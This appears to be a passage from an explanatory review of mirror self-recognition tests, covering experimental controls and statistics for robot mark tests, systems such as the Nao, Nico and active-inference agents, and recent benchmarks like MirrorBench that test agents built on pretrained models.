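It applies less well to a Japanese macaque in *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* (2021). For two weeks, an experimenter touched the monkey and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a mirror. She then repeatedly touched a laser spot on a part of her body that she could see only in the mirror, and she also began to groom areas visible only in the mirror. The experimenters never rewarded her for self-directed behaviour, so the training gave her experience of how touch and movement look in a mirror without teaching her to touch marks. This was only one monkey, though, and Boyle notes that Anderson and Gallup dismissed an earlier result with trained macaques as a simulation of self-recognition.

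All of a robot's behaviour comes from programming or training, so it is useful to ask which part of its test performance the training supplied. Before the test, the engineer should record whether the robot has already seen mirrors or marks, touched its own face, or been rewarded for doing so. A robot that has learned to predict its reflection and, separately, to reach for points on its face resembles the macaque. If it has also practised reaching for red dots in a mirror, it is closer to the pigeons.

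### Controls for a robot

Most of the animal controls carry over to robots with small changes. The first two controls in the table are for a movement-matching test, and the others are for a mark test.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation ruled out if the robot responds correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed playback | Shows the robot video of its own movements, slightly late | It accepts anything that looks like it and makes the same movements |
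| Another body moving in step | Puts an identical robot behind clear glass and has it copy the movements | It accepts anything that moves at roughly the right time |
| Sham mark | Applies a sticker in the same colour as the robot's casing | The handling or feel of the sticker triggers the touch |
| No mirror | Applies a visible mark and covers the mirror | It touches its face anyway, or detects the mark without the mirror |
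| Transparent panel | Replaces the mirror with a clear sheet | Any pane in front of it triggers the touch |
| Marked other | Leaves the robot unmarked and shows it an identical robot with a mark | Seeing a mark on any robot triggers the touch |
| New mark positions | Marks places that never had a mark during training | It has memorized a movement for each trained mark |

Because delayed playback needs a screen, the experimenter should also show live video on that screen, flipped left to right like a reflection. Otherwise, the robot might only be distinguishing a screen from a mirror. Starting with a delay of one second and shortening it would show how late an image can be before the robot rejects it, which Lanillos and colleagues did not measure for TIAGo. The delayed-playback control follows from Bahrick and Watson's suggestion in *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*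 (1985) that perfect contingency may identify the self and imperfect contingency other things. Noticing the contingency is not the same as recognizing oneself, however. In Asendorpf and colleagues' experiment, most toddlers noticed that an adult was imitating them, including most of those who didn't recognize themselves.

An experimenter can test a robot with a second robot that receives the same commands at the same moment and so moves in step with it. *Mirrors and matchings* (Mitchell, 2009) recalls a similar scene in the film *Duck Soup*, where Harpo Marx poses as Groucho's reflection, though Harpo has to guess what Groucho will do. A robot that relies on movement will accept the second robot as its reflection, as it would any perfect imitator. The experimenter can then push the first robot's arm without warning. A reflection would move with the arm, but the second robot would not, because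 it receives only the commands. A robot that compares its joint readings with the image could use this difference to tell them apart.

A sham mark should match the real one in weight, texture, the time it takes to apply and everything else except visibility. Experimenters can also apply both marks at once, so that each trial contains its own control. In *Through the looking glass* (2022), Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues marked dolphins around one eye with visible dye and around the other with transparent dye. A robot marked this way should touch both sides about equally often if it touches its face at random.

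The order of conditions can also affect the results. In 1994 the psychologist Celia Heyes argued that Gallup's chimpanzees might have touched their marks more at the mirror only because the anaesthetic was wearing off, since the period without the mirror always came first. Gallup and colleagues reply that most researchers wait for a full recovery, sometimes for more than 24 hours. They also say that chimpanzees touch the marks most when the mirror first appears and then lose interest, whereas under Heyes's explanation the touching should increase gradually. Order can affect robots too, because their motors warm up and some keep learning during a test. The experimenter should therefore randomize the order of conditions and, unless learning is part of the test, stop the robot from updating its model.

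The experimenter has to check the transparent panel for reflections through the robot's own camera. If the panel is reflective, the robot might respond to its faint reflection, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it responds to any pane. The belugas' panel was partly reflective despite the researchers' efforts, and all four self-directed behaviours that Natasha showed at it came after she had spent time with the mirror.

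The control with a marked second robot addresses a false pass that Boyle describes, in which a subject thinks it sees another animal with a mark and wonders whether it has one too. The second robot should move independently, because the robot being tested could reasonably mistake a marked twin moving in step with it for its own reflection.

### Reading a result

Suppose a robot touches the marked spot in 14 of 20 trials with a visible mark and in 2 of 20 with a sham mark. (All the results below are invented.) Fisher's exact test takes the total of 16 touches as fixed and asks how often chance would divide them so unevenly between the two kinds of trial. The probability of at least 14 falling in the marked trials is

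[C(20,14)·C(20,2) + C(20,15)·C(20,1) + C(20,16)·C(20,0)] / C(40,16) ≈ 0.00012

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, so the two-sided p is about 0.0002.

The statistical test assumes that the trials are independent. If the robot's program never changes and the conditions are identical, repeating a trial adds almost no information. With half as many trials and the same proportions, 7 in 10 against 1 in 10, p rises to about 0.02. Varying the lighting, the robot's starting posture and the angle of the mirror helps make the trials more independent. Someone who doesn't know which trials had a visible mark should count the touches from video with the marked area blurred. The experimenter should also fix the number of trials and the definition of a touch in advance, because a robot given enough attempts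 will eventually pass one by chance.

A small p-value supports the conclusion that the visible mark made a difference, but not any particular account of how. Two robots could produce this result and differ on the other controls:

| Touches in 20 trials | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mark, with mirror | 14 | 14 |
| Sham mark, with mirror | 2 | 2 |
| Visible mark, no mirror | 1 | 1 |
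| Mark on another robot | 13 | 2 |
| Mark in a new position, with mirror | 3 | 13 |

Robot A touches its face whenever it sees a marked robot, but only if the mark is in a position it has practised. It could have a stored arm movement for each practised position and no way to tell its reflection from another robot. Robot B responds only to its own reflection and can find marks in new positions, so neither of those explanations fits its behaviour.

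Even so, Robot B may not have reasoned its way to "that is my body", as Mitchell's deductive account requires. It might follow a fixed rule of reaching for any unfamiliar patch on a figure that moves when the robot does. Or it might ignore movement and recognize the serial number on its own chest, if the other robot has a different one. All three mechanisms would produce the same counts.

An experimenter can switch off one part of a robot's program and repeat the trials, which isn't possible with a whale. If Robot B still touches the mark about 14 times in 20 with movement matching switched off, it wasn't relying on movement. Covering the serial number would test whether it was relying on that instead. To tell whether the robot is following the fixed rule or reasoning about bodies and mirrors, the engineer would have to examine the steps in the program that lead to the reach.

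## Robots that reach for a mark on their own face

To find a mark on its own face, a robot has to notice that its reflection looks different from usual and work out which part of its body the mark is on. In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann and colleagues divided the task into stages and built a version on a Nao robot. The robot reached for sticky notes on its face, but the researchers supplied some of the stages for it.

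### From the mirror to the mark

Mitchell's two accounts list abilities that a subject might need in order to pass. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know what happens between seeing the reflection and touching the mark, so they drew the task as a sequence:

1. Decide that the figure in the mirror is oneself.
2. Notice the mark as something that doesn't belong on the face.
3. Convert the mark's place in the mirror into a place on the body.
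4. Reach for it.

They left out two conditions of Mitchell's deductive account: a full understanding that hidden objects persist, and the ability to think of a body part as an object. Both would be very hard to build into a robot, and they hope a robot can pass the mirror test without them.

The first stage can rely on appearance, movement or both. Movement may be the easier cue, because a reflection moves in time with the subject whatever the reflection's size or angle and whatever the subject is wearing. Mitchell raised a puzzle about relying on appearance. You have to know what your face looks like to recognize it that way, but you may have to recognize it in a mirror to find out. A subject that identifies itself by movement can avoid this puzzle, because it can learn its face from the reflection afterwards and then compare a marked face with what it learned.

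The third stage is the least understood. Hoffmann and colleagues think infants and animals are more likely to locate the mark relative to landmarks such as the nose and mouth than to calculate its position from the geometry of the mirror. The brain could then convert that location into a place to look at or reach for, much as it does when something touches the skin. Hoffmann and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Fuke, Ogino and Asada in which a robot learned where the unseen parts of its face were. The robot estimated its hand's position from the arm's movements and matched that position with what it felt as the hand touched its face.

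The subject might move its hand straight to the mark, steer the hand by watching it in the mirror, or touch nearby and feel its way to the mark. Research suggests that infants use the first method to reach for ordinary objects, because they look at the target throughout the reach instead of looking back and forth between target and hand. It is not yet known whether they do the same at a mirror.

The subject also needs a reason to reach for the mark. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the reason shouldn't be an external reward, because a subject rewarded for touching marks could learn to pass the test without recognizing itself or knowing its own face.

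### Learning a face and spotting what is wrong with it

Hoffmann and colleagues placed the Nao at a fixed distance from a mirror and assumed that it already recognized the face in the mirror as its own. They didn't include a method for this recognition, but one like TIAGo's, which identifies a reflection by its movement, might work.

The researchers began in a simulator with 1,300 greyscale images of the robot's reflection, cropped to the head. The head turned and tilted at random by up to 5 degrees either way. They trained two neural networks on 80% of the images and kept the rest for testing. One network, an autoencoder, compressed the current image and rebuilt it. The other took only the two head angles and generated the face the robot should see. This network is close to a forward model, although it predicts from the robot's posture without a motor command. Both networks had a mean squared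 error of about 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 0.1 per pixel.

With errors of that size, the robot can't treat every difference as a mark. Eyes, mouths and patches of reflected light are hard to predict even on a clean face. The program therefore calculated the average error for each pixel, μ, and the variance of that error, σ². It then scored each pixel of a new image:

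score = (|I − Î| − μ) / σ²

Here, I is the actual brightness and Î is the predicted brightness. The table applies the formula to invented cases. Its last column divides by the standard deviation, σ, instead.

| What has changed | Usual error | Variance | Error now | Score | Score using σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker on the forehead | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A glint in the eye | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 30 | 3 |
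| A sticker over the eye | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 50 | 5 |
| A faint shadow on the forehead | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 100 | 1 |

The glint causes a larger error than the sticker on the forehead, but the weighting gives it a much lower score because errors are common around the eye. Hoffmann and colleagues call the score a Mahalanobis distance, which for a single pixel would mean dividing by σ. Their formula divides by the variance instead, which penalizes the variable parts of the face more heavily. In this example, it ranks a faint shadow above a bold sticker over the eye, while dividing by σ ranks them correctly. The researchers found that the high variance around the eyes affected detection.

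The program kept the pixels that scored above a threshold, discarded any patch of fewer than 30 adjoining pixels and treated the most salient remaining patch as the mark. To test this, the researchers added a mark of random colour and position to each test image, for example a rectangle of 14 by 14 pixels, and measured how much of the detected patch lay on the mark. The two networks did about equally well. When the researchers removed the weighting by setting every variance to 1, many parts of the face stood out and the program detected the mark poorly.

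This measure penalizes a patch that spreads beyond the mark but not a patch that misses most of the mark. A patch of 30 pixels inside a mark of 196 would get a perfect score. Every test image had a mark, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would find a patch on a clean face. That rate matters for a robot that reaches whenever it finds a patch.

### A reach learned by hand

For the real robot, the researchers trained the network that uses head angles on 800 images of the robot's reflection. They then taught the robot to reach by physically moving its arm and head until its hand was close to a mark. Each time, they recorded the mark's position in the image and the angles of five joints: two in the neck, two in the left shoulder and one in the left elbow. A small second network, with ten hidden units and 85 adjustable numbers, learned to convert the mark's two image coordinates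 into the five angles.

This method skips the third stage. The robot has only learned which posture goes with each position in the image, and has no estimate of where the mark is on its face or in space. If it stood farther from the mirror, its face would look smaller, and the same position in the image could correspond to a different part of the face.

In the final test, the researchers stuck notes of various colours and sizes on the Nao's face and moved the note after each reach. They repeated the procedure with a second Nao, which had custom covers and pressure-sensitive skin over its face. They had to retrain the networks for this robot. They show three successful trials with each robot and assess the behaviour qualitatively, so there is no success rate to compare with an animal's.

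The design allows some predictions about how the Nao would do on the controls for a mark test. Its program uses no touch, so the feel of a sham mark couldn't trigger a reach. The robot can also reach for positions between those it was taught. But the program doesn't check whose face is in view. If an identical Nao with a note on its forehead stood where the reflection should be, with its head at the same angle, the first robot would reach for its own unmarked forehead.

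Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they bypassed some of the stages with engineered solutions. Their main technical contribution is the second stage, in which the robot learns what its face looks like and detects a change. The experiment shows that a robot can use prediction error to find a mark, but not how it could recognize itself, notice the mark and work out where to reach without part of the solution being built in.

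### The self-prior

The Nao's prediction error triggers the reach, but a separately trained network determines where the hand goes. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that active inference could connect the two, so that the robot would move to reduce the visual error. Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, explored a similar idea using touch in a simulation. They gave an agent a "self-prior", a learned model of how probable each pattern of sensations is, given what the agent has usually sensed. A sticker on its arm produces an improbable pattern, and the agent looks for actions that will make its sensations familiar again.

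To choose between plans, the agent has to consider sensations it hasn't had yet. It does so by estimating the expected free energy, G, of each plan:

G ≈ −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(q(s|o) ‖ q(s))] − E[H(q(a|s))]

E is an average over what the agent expects to happen, o is an observation, s is a hidden state such as "there is a sticker on my arm", and a is an action. The agent prefers plans with a low G. The first term is low when a plan leads to observations the agent prefers, which p̃(o) describes. The second lowers G when the observations would change the agent's beliefs, measured by the divergence D between q(s|o), its belief after the observation, and q(s), its belief before. The third lowers G when the plan keeps a variety of actions open, measured by their entropy, H.

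In most active-inference systems, a designer chooses the preferences p̃(o) and they stay fixed. A designer who made "no sticker" a preference would in effect be telling the agent what to do. Kim and colleagues instead divided the observations into those that matter for survival, o_E, and those that can vary harmlessly, o_I, such as the pattern of touch on the arm. They treated the two as independent, so the preference splits into a sum:

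ln p̃(o) = ln p̃(o_E) + ln p̃(o_I)

The second part is the self-prior, which the agent learns from experience. Suppose the arm can feel only two ways, and the agent has learned a probability of 0.999 for "no sticker" and 0.001 for "sticker" (these numbers are invented). Leaving the sticker alone contributes −ln 0.001, or 6.9, to G. A reach that removes it four times in five contributes about 1.4, so the agent reaches unless the other terms outweigh the difference. If the sticker stayed on while the agent kept learning, the agent might eventually learn equal probabilities for the two. Each would then contribute 0.69, and the self-prior would give the agent no reason to remove the sticker.

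In the 2025 simulation, the agent felt a sticker on its left arm and reached for it with its right hand. There was no mirror, so it didn't have to recognize a reflection or work out the sticker's position from one. Kim, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2026) added a mirror in *Active Inference with a Self-Prior in the Mirror-Mark Task*. Their simulated infant had vision and proprioception but no touch. It removed the sticker in about 70% of cases, without any reward.

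The lack of touch makes this result more informative, because the infant had to detect the sticker by sight. This rules out the possibility that it felt the sticker, which researchers use a sham mark to test for in animals. The 70% may still include cases where the infant's hand knocked the sticker off by chance, and a condition with the mirror covered would measure how often that happens.

"Without reward" also needs qualifying, because the researchers decided that the agent should prefer the familiar, although nobody rewarded it for removing the sticker and it learned for itself what its body is normally like. Animals might not be motivated by this preference. Gallup and colleagues report that their chimpanzees looked at their fingers after touching the marks, and that some smelled them. This looks more like gathering information than restoring a familiar appearance. The second term of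 G could produce such behaviour, so the theory can accommodate either motive, and the chimpanzees' behaviour alone isn't evidence for or against it.

The name "self-prior" can also mislead. The model measures how familiar a pattern of sensations is, and a robot's usual view could include the wall behind it as well as its face. A new poster on the wall would then be unfamiliar, just as a sticker on the face would be. To treat only the sticker as a change to itself, the robot would have to learn which parts of the view vary with its posture, or its designer would have to limit the inputs to the body.

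### Working out where a reflection comes from

A robot can also handle the third stage with geometry. An object in a flat mirror appears to be as far behind the glass as it really is in front. If x′ is the apparent position, the real position is

x = x′ − 2(n·x′ − d)n

where n is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to the mirror and d is the mirror's distance from the origin along that direction. A robot half a metre from a mirror sees its nose a metre away, and the formula puts it back on its face. The calculation is sensitive to the mirror's angle. If the robot's estimate of the angle is wrong by one degree, the result is wrong by about 17 mm at this distance.

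In *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot* (2012), Hart and Scassellati used a robot named Nico, which had learned in earlier work how its body relates to what its cameras see. Nico held its hand in several positions in front of a mirror, and the program looked for a viewpoint from which the hand would appear as it did in the reflection. Nico could then treat the mirror as a second, virtual camera at that viewpoint.

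The researchers compared the hand's reconstructed position with the one given by Nico's model of its arm. The two differed by 31.55 mm on average when Nico used the mirror and by 5.12 mm when its cameras saw the hand directly. In the camera image, the average error was 18.47 pixels with the mirror and 5.66 without it. An error of 3 cm could make the robot miss a small mark, although it could correct the reach by touch. But unlike the Nao's shortcut, the method gives a position in space, so in principle Nico could use it to locate any object in the mirror.

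Some press reports went further, such as Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror*, which said that Nico "has been able to pass the test". But the article describes the robot seeing its hand in the mirror and recognizing it by a visual token attached to the hand. This differs from finding an unexpected mark, because the program already knew what the token looked like and which part of the body it was on. In August 2012, *Robot NICO learning self awareness using mirrors* (2012) reported that Hart and Scassellati expected Nico to pass "within the next couple of months".

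Hart told Yale Daily News that in the planned test, Nico would first learn a three-dimensional model of its body and colouring. Hart would then change something about its appearance, and Nico would use a reflective surface to identify where it was different. This would have tested the second stage on the whole body, and the geometry could have supplied the third stage. Ambarish Goswami, a scientist at the Honda Research Institute, told the newspaper that the limited self-awareness the researchers planned to test for was "purely an image-processing program". That is a fair description of the proposed method, but it doesn't show that the test would have been easy, or that a better one would involve something other than image processing.

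### A robot that talks to itself

*Robot passes the mirror test* (Pipitone and Chella, 2021) focuses on the first stage. The robot converts signals into symbols and reasons about them in "inner speech", a dialogue with itself, to infer whether the robot in the mirror is itself. Pipitone and Chella draw on psychological work that links inner speech to self-reflection, and present their method as an alternative to matching felt movement with seen movement. Hoffmann and colleagues mention earlier work by Bringsjord and colleagues in which a Nao robot also passed a mirror test by logical reasoning.

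This system comes closer than the others to Mitchell's deductive account, in which the subject reasons its way to the conclusion. One advantage is that an observer can follow the steps. However, a symbol such as "it moves when I move" already contains much of the answer, and a program has to produce it from camera and motor signals. If that program is reliable, a single rule could reach the same verdict without inner speech. A researcher could test whether the inner speech matters by removing it, leaving the symbols in place and seeing whether the robot makes more mistakes.

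### Recognizing oneself and looking away

All these systems depend on the assumption that a subject that recognizes itself will respond to the mark. Bauermeister and Lanillos (2022), in *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition*, point to evidence that children may not. Children in cultures with higher parental authority are less inclined to remove the mark. Children who have already passed the test become less motivated to respond to a mark when people around them have one too. Children also typically react to their reflection with something like embarrassment, shyness or puzzlement at about the age when they begin to pass.

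The researchers simulated an agent that could look at a mirror, at a wall or at a video of someone else's face. The agent had a mood and a matching facial expression (happy, neutral or sad), and it preferred to see itself only if it was happy or neutral. It also had a valence, positive or negative, which reflected its confidence in its plans. Its valence rose when events turned out as it expected and fell when they didn't.

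Each run had eight trials of three steps. In the first experiment, the agent was sad and believed it was sad, but this belief had little influence on what it expected its face to look like. It chose the video first and became less certain of its own expression as it watched the other face. It then went to the mirror, and its valence dropped when it saw itself frowning. It went back to the video, where its valence recovered enough for the program to change its mood to neutral. It then returned to the mirror and spent the remaining trials smiling at itself.

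In the second experiment, the agent's belief about its mood strongly influenced what it expected to see. It stayed away from the mirror for longer because it expected a sad face, and it was also slower to notice when its mood had changed.

The simulation shows how an agent that recognizes itself could have a reason to avoid mirrors, so a failure to touch a mark need not mean a failure of recognition. It is weaker as an account of how embarrassment arises, because the researchers gave the agent its dislike of seeing itself sad, and they accept that the rules linking its valence to its mood are arbitrary. The simulation also included no mark, and the agent didn't have to work out that the reflection was its own, since looking at the mirror made it attend to its own expression.

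### Whether an engineered pass counts

In a 2015 review, Anderson and Gallup objected to the idea that a robot could show how animals recognize themselves. Lanillos and colleagues quote them as writing that if researchers simulate features of self-recognition by training or programming, the mechanisms need not be "the same, similar, or even remotely related". Gallup and colleagues objected to the trained pigeons for the same reason.

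Gallup's chimpanzees were already grooming themselves at the mirror, so touching the mark was one piece of evidence among several. With the Nao, the touch is nearly all the evidence there is, because nothing in its program would make it use a mirror to inspect itself for any other purpose. *MirrorBench* (2026), which looks at mirror tests for newer AI models, notes that robot studies typically simplify the procedure.

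Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that the simplifications make it debatable whether robots recognize themselves in the way chimpanzees do. They focus on how a robot learns about its body through movement and sensation, and they suggest that a subject could partly pass the mirror test without being self-conscious. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the test as a process rather than a single pass or fail. They want to build its stages one by one and compare each with what infants and animals do.

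The objection that identical touches can have different causes is correct, but it applies to animals as well. If a robot can touch the mark without any concept of itself, the touch alone can't prove that a chimpanzee has one. The Nao supports this argument only weakly, because people moved its arm to the right places during training and nobody did that for the chimpanzees. A simulated infant that works out the reach for itself supports it more strongly.

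The most useful reply would be to measure which mechanism a subject uses. Hoffmann and colleagues propose recording where subjects look, how long they take, how accurately they reach, whether they touch the correct spot on the wrong side of the face, and whether they use touch to correct a miss. They also suggest using a distorting mirror. A subject that guides its hand by its reflection should make different errors with that mirror than one that remembers the mark as "just above the eyebrow". The Nao would move its arm to the posture it had learned for that point in the image and could not correct a miss.

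They also suggest comparing reaches for a mark seen in the mirror with reaches for a target the subject can feel. If infants easily find a vibrating spot on the forehead but miss a visible mark in the same place, their difficulty probably lies in the first three stages, not in moving the arm. Researchers could run the same comparison on a robot with sensitive skin, such as the second Nao, and see whether its errors resemble the infants'.

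### What each system learned, was given or skipped

In the table, "given" means the designers supplied the answer or the rule, and "skipped" means the reported result doesn't depend on that stage.

| System | Recognize itself | Notice the mark | Convert its location | Reach | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nao, Hoffmann and colleagues | Given | Learned from images of its face | Skipped | Learned from hand-guided poses | Given: a detected mark triggers a reach |
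| Simulated agent with touch, Kim and colleagues | Skipped: no mirror | Learned, by touch | Skipped: no mirror | Planned by active inference | Preference for the familiar given, what is familiar learned |
| Simulated infant, Kim, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi | No separate step | Learned, by sight | Handled within the planned reach | Planned by active inference | Preference for the familiar given, what is familiar learned |
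| Nico, Hart and Scassellati | Given: a token on its hand | Skipped | Calculated after learning the mirror's viewpoint | Skipped | Skipped |
| Inner-speech robot, Pipitone and Chella | Inferred from symbols | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |
| Simulated agent with moods, Bauermeister and Lanillos | Given | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Preferences given, valence updated by experience |

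## Mirror tests of agents built on pretrained models

TIAGo and the Nao learned what they needed for the mirror test from their own movements or images of their own faces. More recently, researchers have run mirror tests on systems built on large general-purpose models. Some use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Others use general robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, after five practice runs at each.

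Passing a mirror test could mean something different for an agent built on a pretrained model. The model's training data includes text about mirrors, and probably about Gallup's chimpanzees, so it may produce the right behaviour from that text. It can also talk fluently about itself even if what it says isn't based on anything it has sensed, and it may have no forward model of the body it controls.

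Chen and colleagues found signs of this last gap when they gave vision-language models the same task as their trained network. The models were given the robot's joint angles and had to pick out its body from two, so guessing would be right half the time. When the other body was a person, GPT-5.5 was right in 43% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 63%. When it was an identical robot, they scored 62% and 59%. LLaVA v1.6, an older open model, scored 77% with a person but 49% with an identical robot, so it was probably choosing whichever body looked like a robot. The trained network was almost never wrong, but it had learned from thousands of frames of this robot, while the general models had no practice. The comparison shows that general training didn't connect these joint angles to a visible body, but not how quickly a general model could learn the connection.

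### A robot that describes itself

The simplest way to test a model that can talk is to ask it what it is. *Sensorimotor features of self-awareness in multimodal large language models* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reports a test of this kind, without a mirror, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and a wheeled robot. At each step, the model received the robot's position, speed and acceleration, the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, a camera image and a summary of its earlier answers. It then estimated what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what surrounded it. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored each answer from 0 to 5.

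The model's first answer, "static sensing unit", scored 0 for identity. It soon began to describe itself as a mobile robot, and its identity score settled at around 4. Over 657 observations, its scores averaged 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings. The researchers concluded that such models "exhibit emergent self-awareness" when they have suitable information about the world and themselves.

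The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that the model can interpret a robot's sensor log. An engineer could recognize a mobile robot from the same wheel speeds, obstacle distances and camera view from near the floor, without mistaking it for their own body. A useful control would be to ask the model what produced the data instead of what the model itself is. If the answers matched, the experiment would not show that the model treats the robot as itself.

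A separate navigation program drove the robot, so the model had no commands of its own to compare with what it sensed. The prompt also ruled out the answer "unknown", so the model had to guess whenever it was uncertain.

The scores are also hard to interpret. The model's average size estimates were wrong by 41% to 56%, yet they scored 3.14 out of 5. When the researchers removed one input at a time, the size score rose in all five cases, to between 3.59 and 3.99, which is difficult to reconcile with their claim that the complete set of inputs outperformed every reduced one. Removing the camera did lower the identity score, to 1.66, and the model then routinely described itself as an inspection drone.

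### Reaching for a mark with less and less help

*MirrorBench* replaces the interview with a simulated mark test. A body with a mark on it faces a mirror, and at each step the model moves a hand in one of six directions. The trial ends when the hand is close enough to the mark or the model has used ten steps more than the shortest route requires. The test uses four human and three robotic bodies, and only the prompt changes across its four levels.

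| Level | What the prompt reveals | Best success rate among 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a mirror, the mark is on the model's own body, and here is how to reason about it step by step | 50% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| 1 | There is a mirror, and the mark is on the model's own body | 27% (GPT-4.1) |
| 2 | The mark is on the model's own body | 0% |
| 3 | Neither fact | 3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

People using the same views and controls succeeded every time, while an agent that moved at random succeeded in 1.5% of trials. The 3% success rate at Level 3 probably means two successes in 66 trials, so it is little evidence of recognition.

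The sharpest change comes between Levels 1 and 2, when the prompt stops mentioning the mirror. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the hand closer to the mark on 67% of its steps at Level 0 but on only 27% at Level 2, compared with 49% for random movement. A model that couldn't find the mark should do about as well as chance, so doing much worse suggests that the model found the mark in the image but moved the hand towards the reflection, away from the real body. *MirrorBench* describes this as confusing the mirrored body with the physical one.

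At the first three levels, the prompt states whose body carries the mark. The designers thus supply self-recognition, as with the Nao, and mainly test whether the model can convert a location in the mirror into a location on the body. Level 3 leaves recognition to the model but gives it little evidence. The model controls only a hand and has no joint readings, so it can't check whether the posture of the body in the mirror matches its own.

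Averaged over all models and measures, robot bodies were harder than human bodies at every level. In Level 0 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 54% of the time with human bodies and 17% with robot bodies, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with robot bodies (61%) than with human ones (46%). The researchers attribute the difficulty to training data that consists mainly of images and text about people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

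### Finding out one's own colour

Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR on the Wall*, tested whether a model could learn something about its body from a mirror and act on it. The model controlled a simulated humanoid and saw through a first-person camera that never showed the humanoid's body directly. It had up to 100 steps to explore a room, find out what colour its body was and walk to whichever of three cubes matched. The mirror was unlabelled, but the prompt told the model to identify its colour "using mirror evidence".

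The researchers tested eight models under five conditions, with 21 episodes each. The table gives the number of successes for five of the models. Choosing a cube at random would succeed in an average of 7 of the 21 episodes in each of the first four conditions. The fifth had no cubes, and the model only had to report its own colour.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and a false statement | Mirror and other robots | Clutter and a partly hidden reflection |
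|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

The second condition makes it possible to estimate how much the mirror contributed. Suppose a model reads its colour from the mirror in a fraction u of episodes and otherwise does as well as it would without one. If m is its success rate with the mirror and g its rate without, then

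m = u + (1 − u)g, so u = (m − g) / (1 − g)

This gives 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.67 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, 0.41 for GPT 5.1 and about 0.1 for the other two. Claude's 11 successes without a mirror could be chance. Guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time, so one such result among eight models isn't surprising. Several models fell below 7 because they often ran out of steps without choosing. This was the right response because they had no evidence and their instructions were to keep exploring if uncertain.

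The estimate reflects what a model did, which may be less than it could do. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 9 times when it was alone with the mirror and 15 times when other robots were in the room, possibly because it chose too early when alone. When alone, it chose after 24 steps on average and saw the mirror before choosing in 76% of episodes, compared with 43 steps and 95% when other robots were present.

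In the third condition, the system prompt began by telling the model the wrong colour for its robot body. Claude's successes fell from 19 to 3, although it saw the mirror in every episode. GPT 5.1 stayed at 11. Ziliotto and colleagues treat this as a test of whether a model trusts vision over language. But models are supposed to follow instructions in the system prompt, so Claude may have read its colour correctly and deferred to the prompt. It named the right colour in only 6 of the 21 episodes, which suggests that this happened at most occasionally.

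The condition with other robots comes closest to testing self-other distinction. Up to six other robots moved around the room, some perhaps in the same colour as the model's own body, and the test was whether the model could find the reflection that moved with its own actions. Three of the eight models succeeded in 14 or 15 episodes. However, a model received only one image at a time, along with text about its previous step, so it had to compare movements using its own written description of what it had seen before. It could also have used a shortcut, such as choosing the figure directly opposite, and it isn't clear from the scores which method it used.

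All the models did worse in the last condition than with a clear mirror, and Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that self-identification is brittle when something partly hides the reflection. But the drop can't be attributed to the hidden reflection alone, because that condition also added clutter and moving robots. Its prompt also asked the model to explore the room and observe the other robots, and never to work out its own colour. Many models gave no colour at the end, which is a reasonable response to that prompt.

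### What a self-description is worth

Ziliotto and colleagues also recorded every colour that a model gave as its own. Without a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour in all 21 episodes and was right at least once in 16 of them. It had no evidence about its colour, but a model that names several colours is likely to name the right one eventually. Even with the mirror present, it named a colour before seeing the mirror in 13 episodes. When the prompt contained the false statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right colour at some point in 20 episodes but chose the right cube in only 7. The researchers conclude that self-referential language isn't enough to show that a model has identified itself.

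That is right for a single statement, but self-descriptions are more informative when an experimenter compares them across conditions. GPT 5.1 named its true colour in 17 episodes with the mirror and in none without it, a clearer difference than in its cube choices, which were right in 11 episodes with the mirror and 4 without. The small model Ministral 3 14B named the right colour in 14 episodes with the mirror and 2 without, but even with the mirror it chose the right cube in only 2, usually because it ran out of steps before choosing. Its statements show that it often worked out its colour but failed to finish the task, whereas its actions alone would have suggested that it could not use the mirror at all.

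A robot's self-description is better evidence if it changes when the robot's body changes and disappears when the relevant information is removed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues partly tested this by removing inputs, but they never changed the robot.

Another approach avoids self-description. In *a mirror test for llms*, a text-only game posted on LessWrong, a language model receives messages from two sources, one of which repeats whatever the model has just written. The model can write anything for up to 20 turns and has one chance to identify the mirror. This is a contingency test like Stoytchev's, with unusual words in place of random arm movements. A few lines of ordinary code could win every time by comparing the messages, so a pass shows that the model checked which source depended on its output but doesn't show how the model represents itself.

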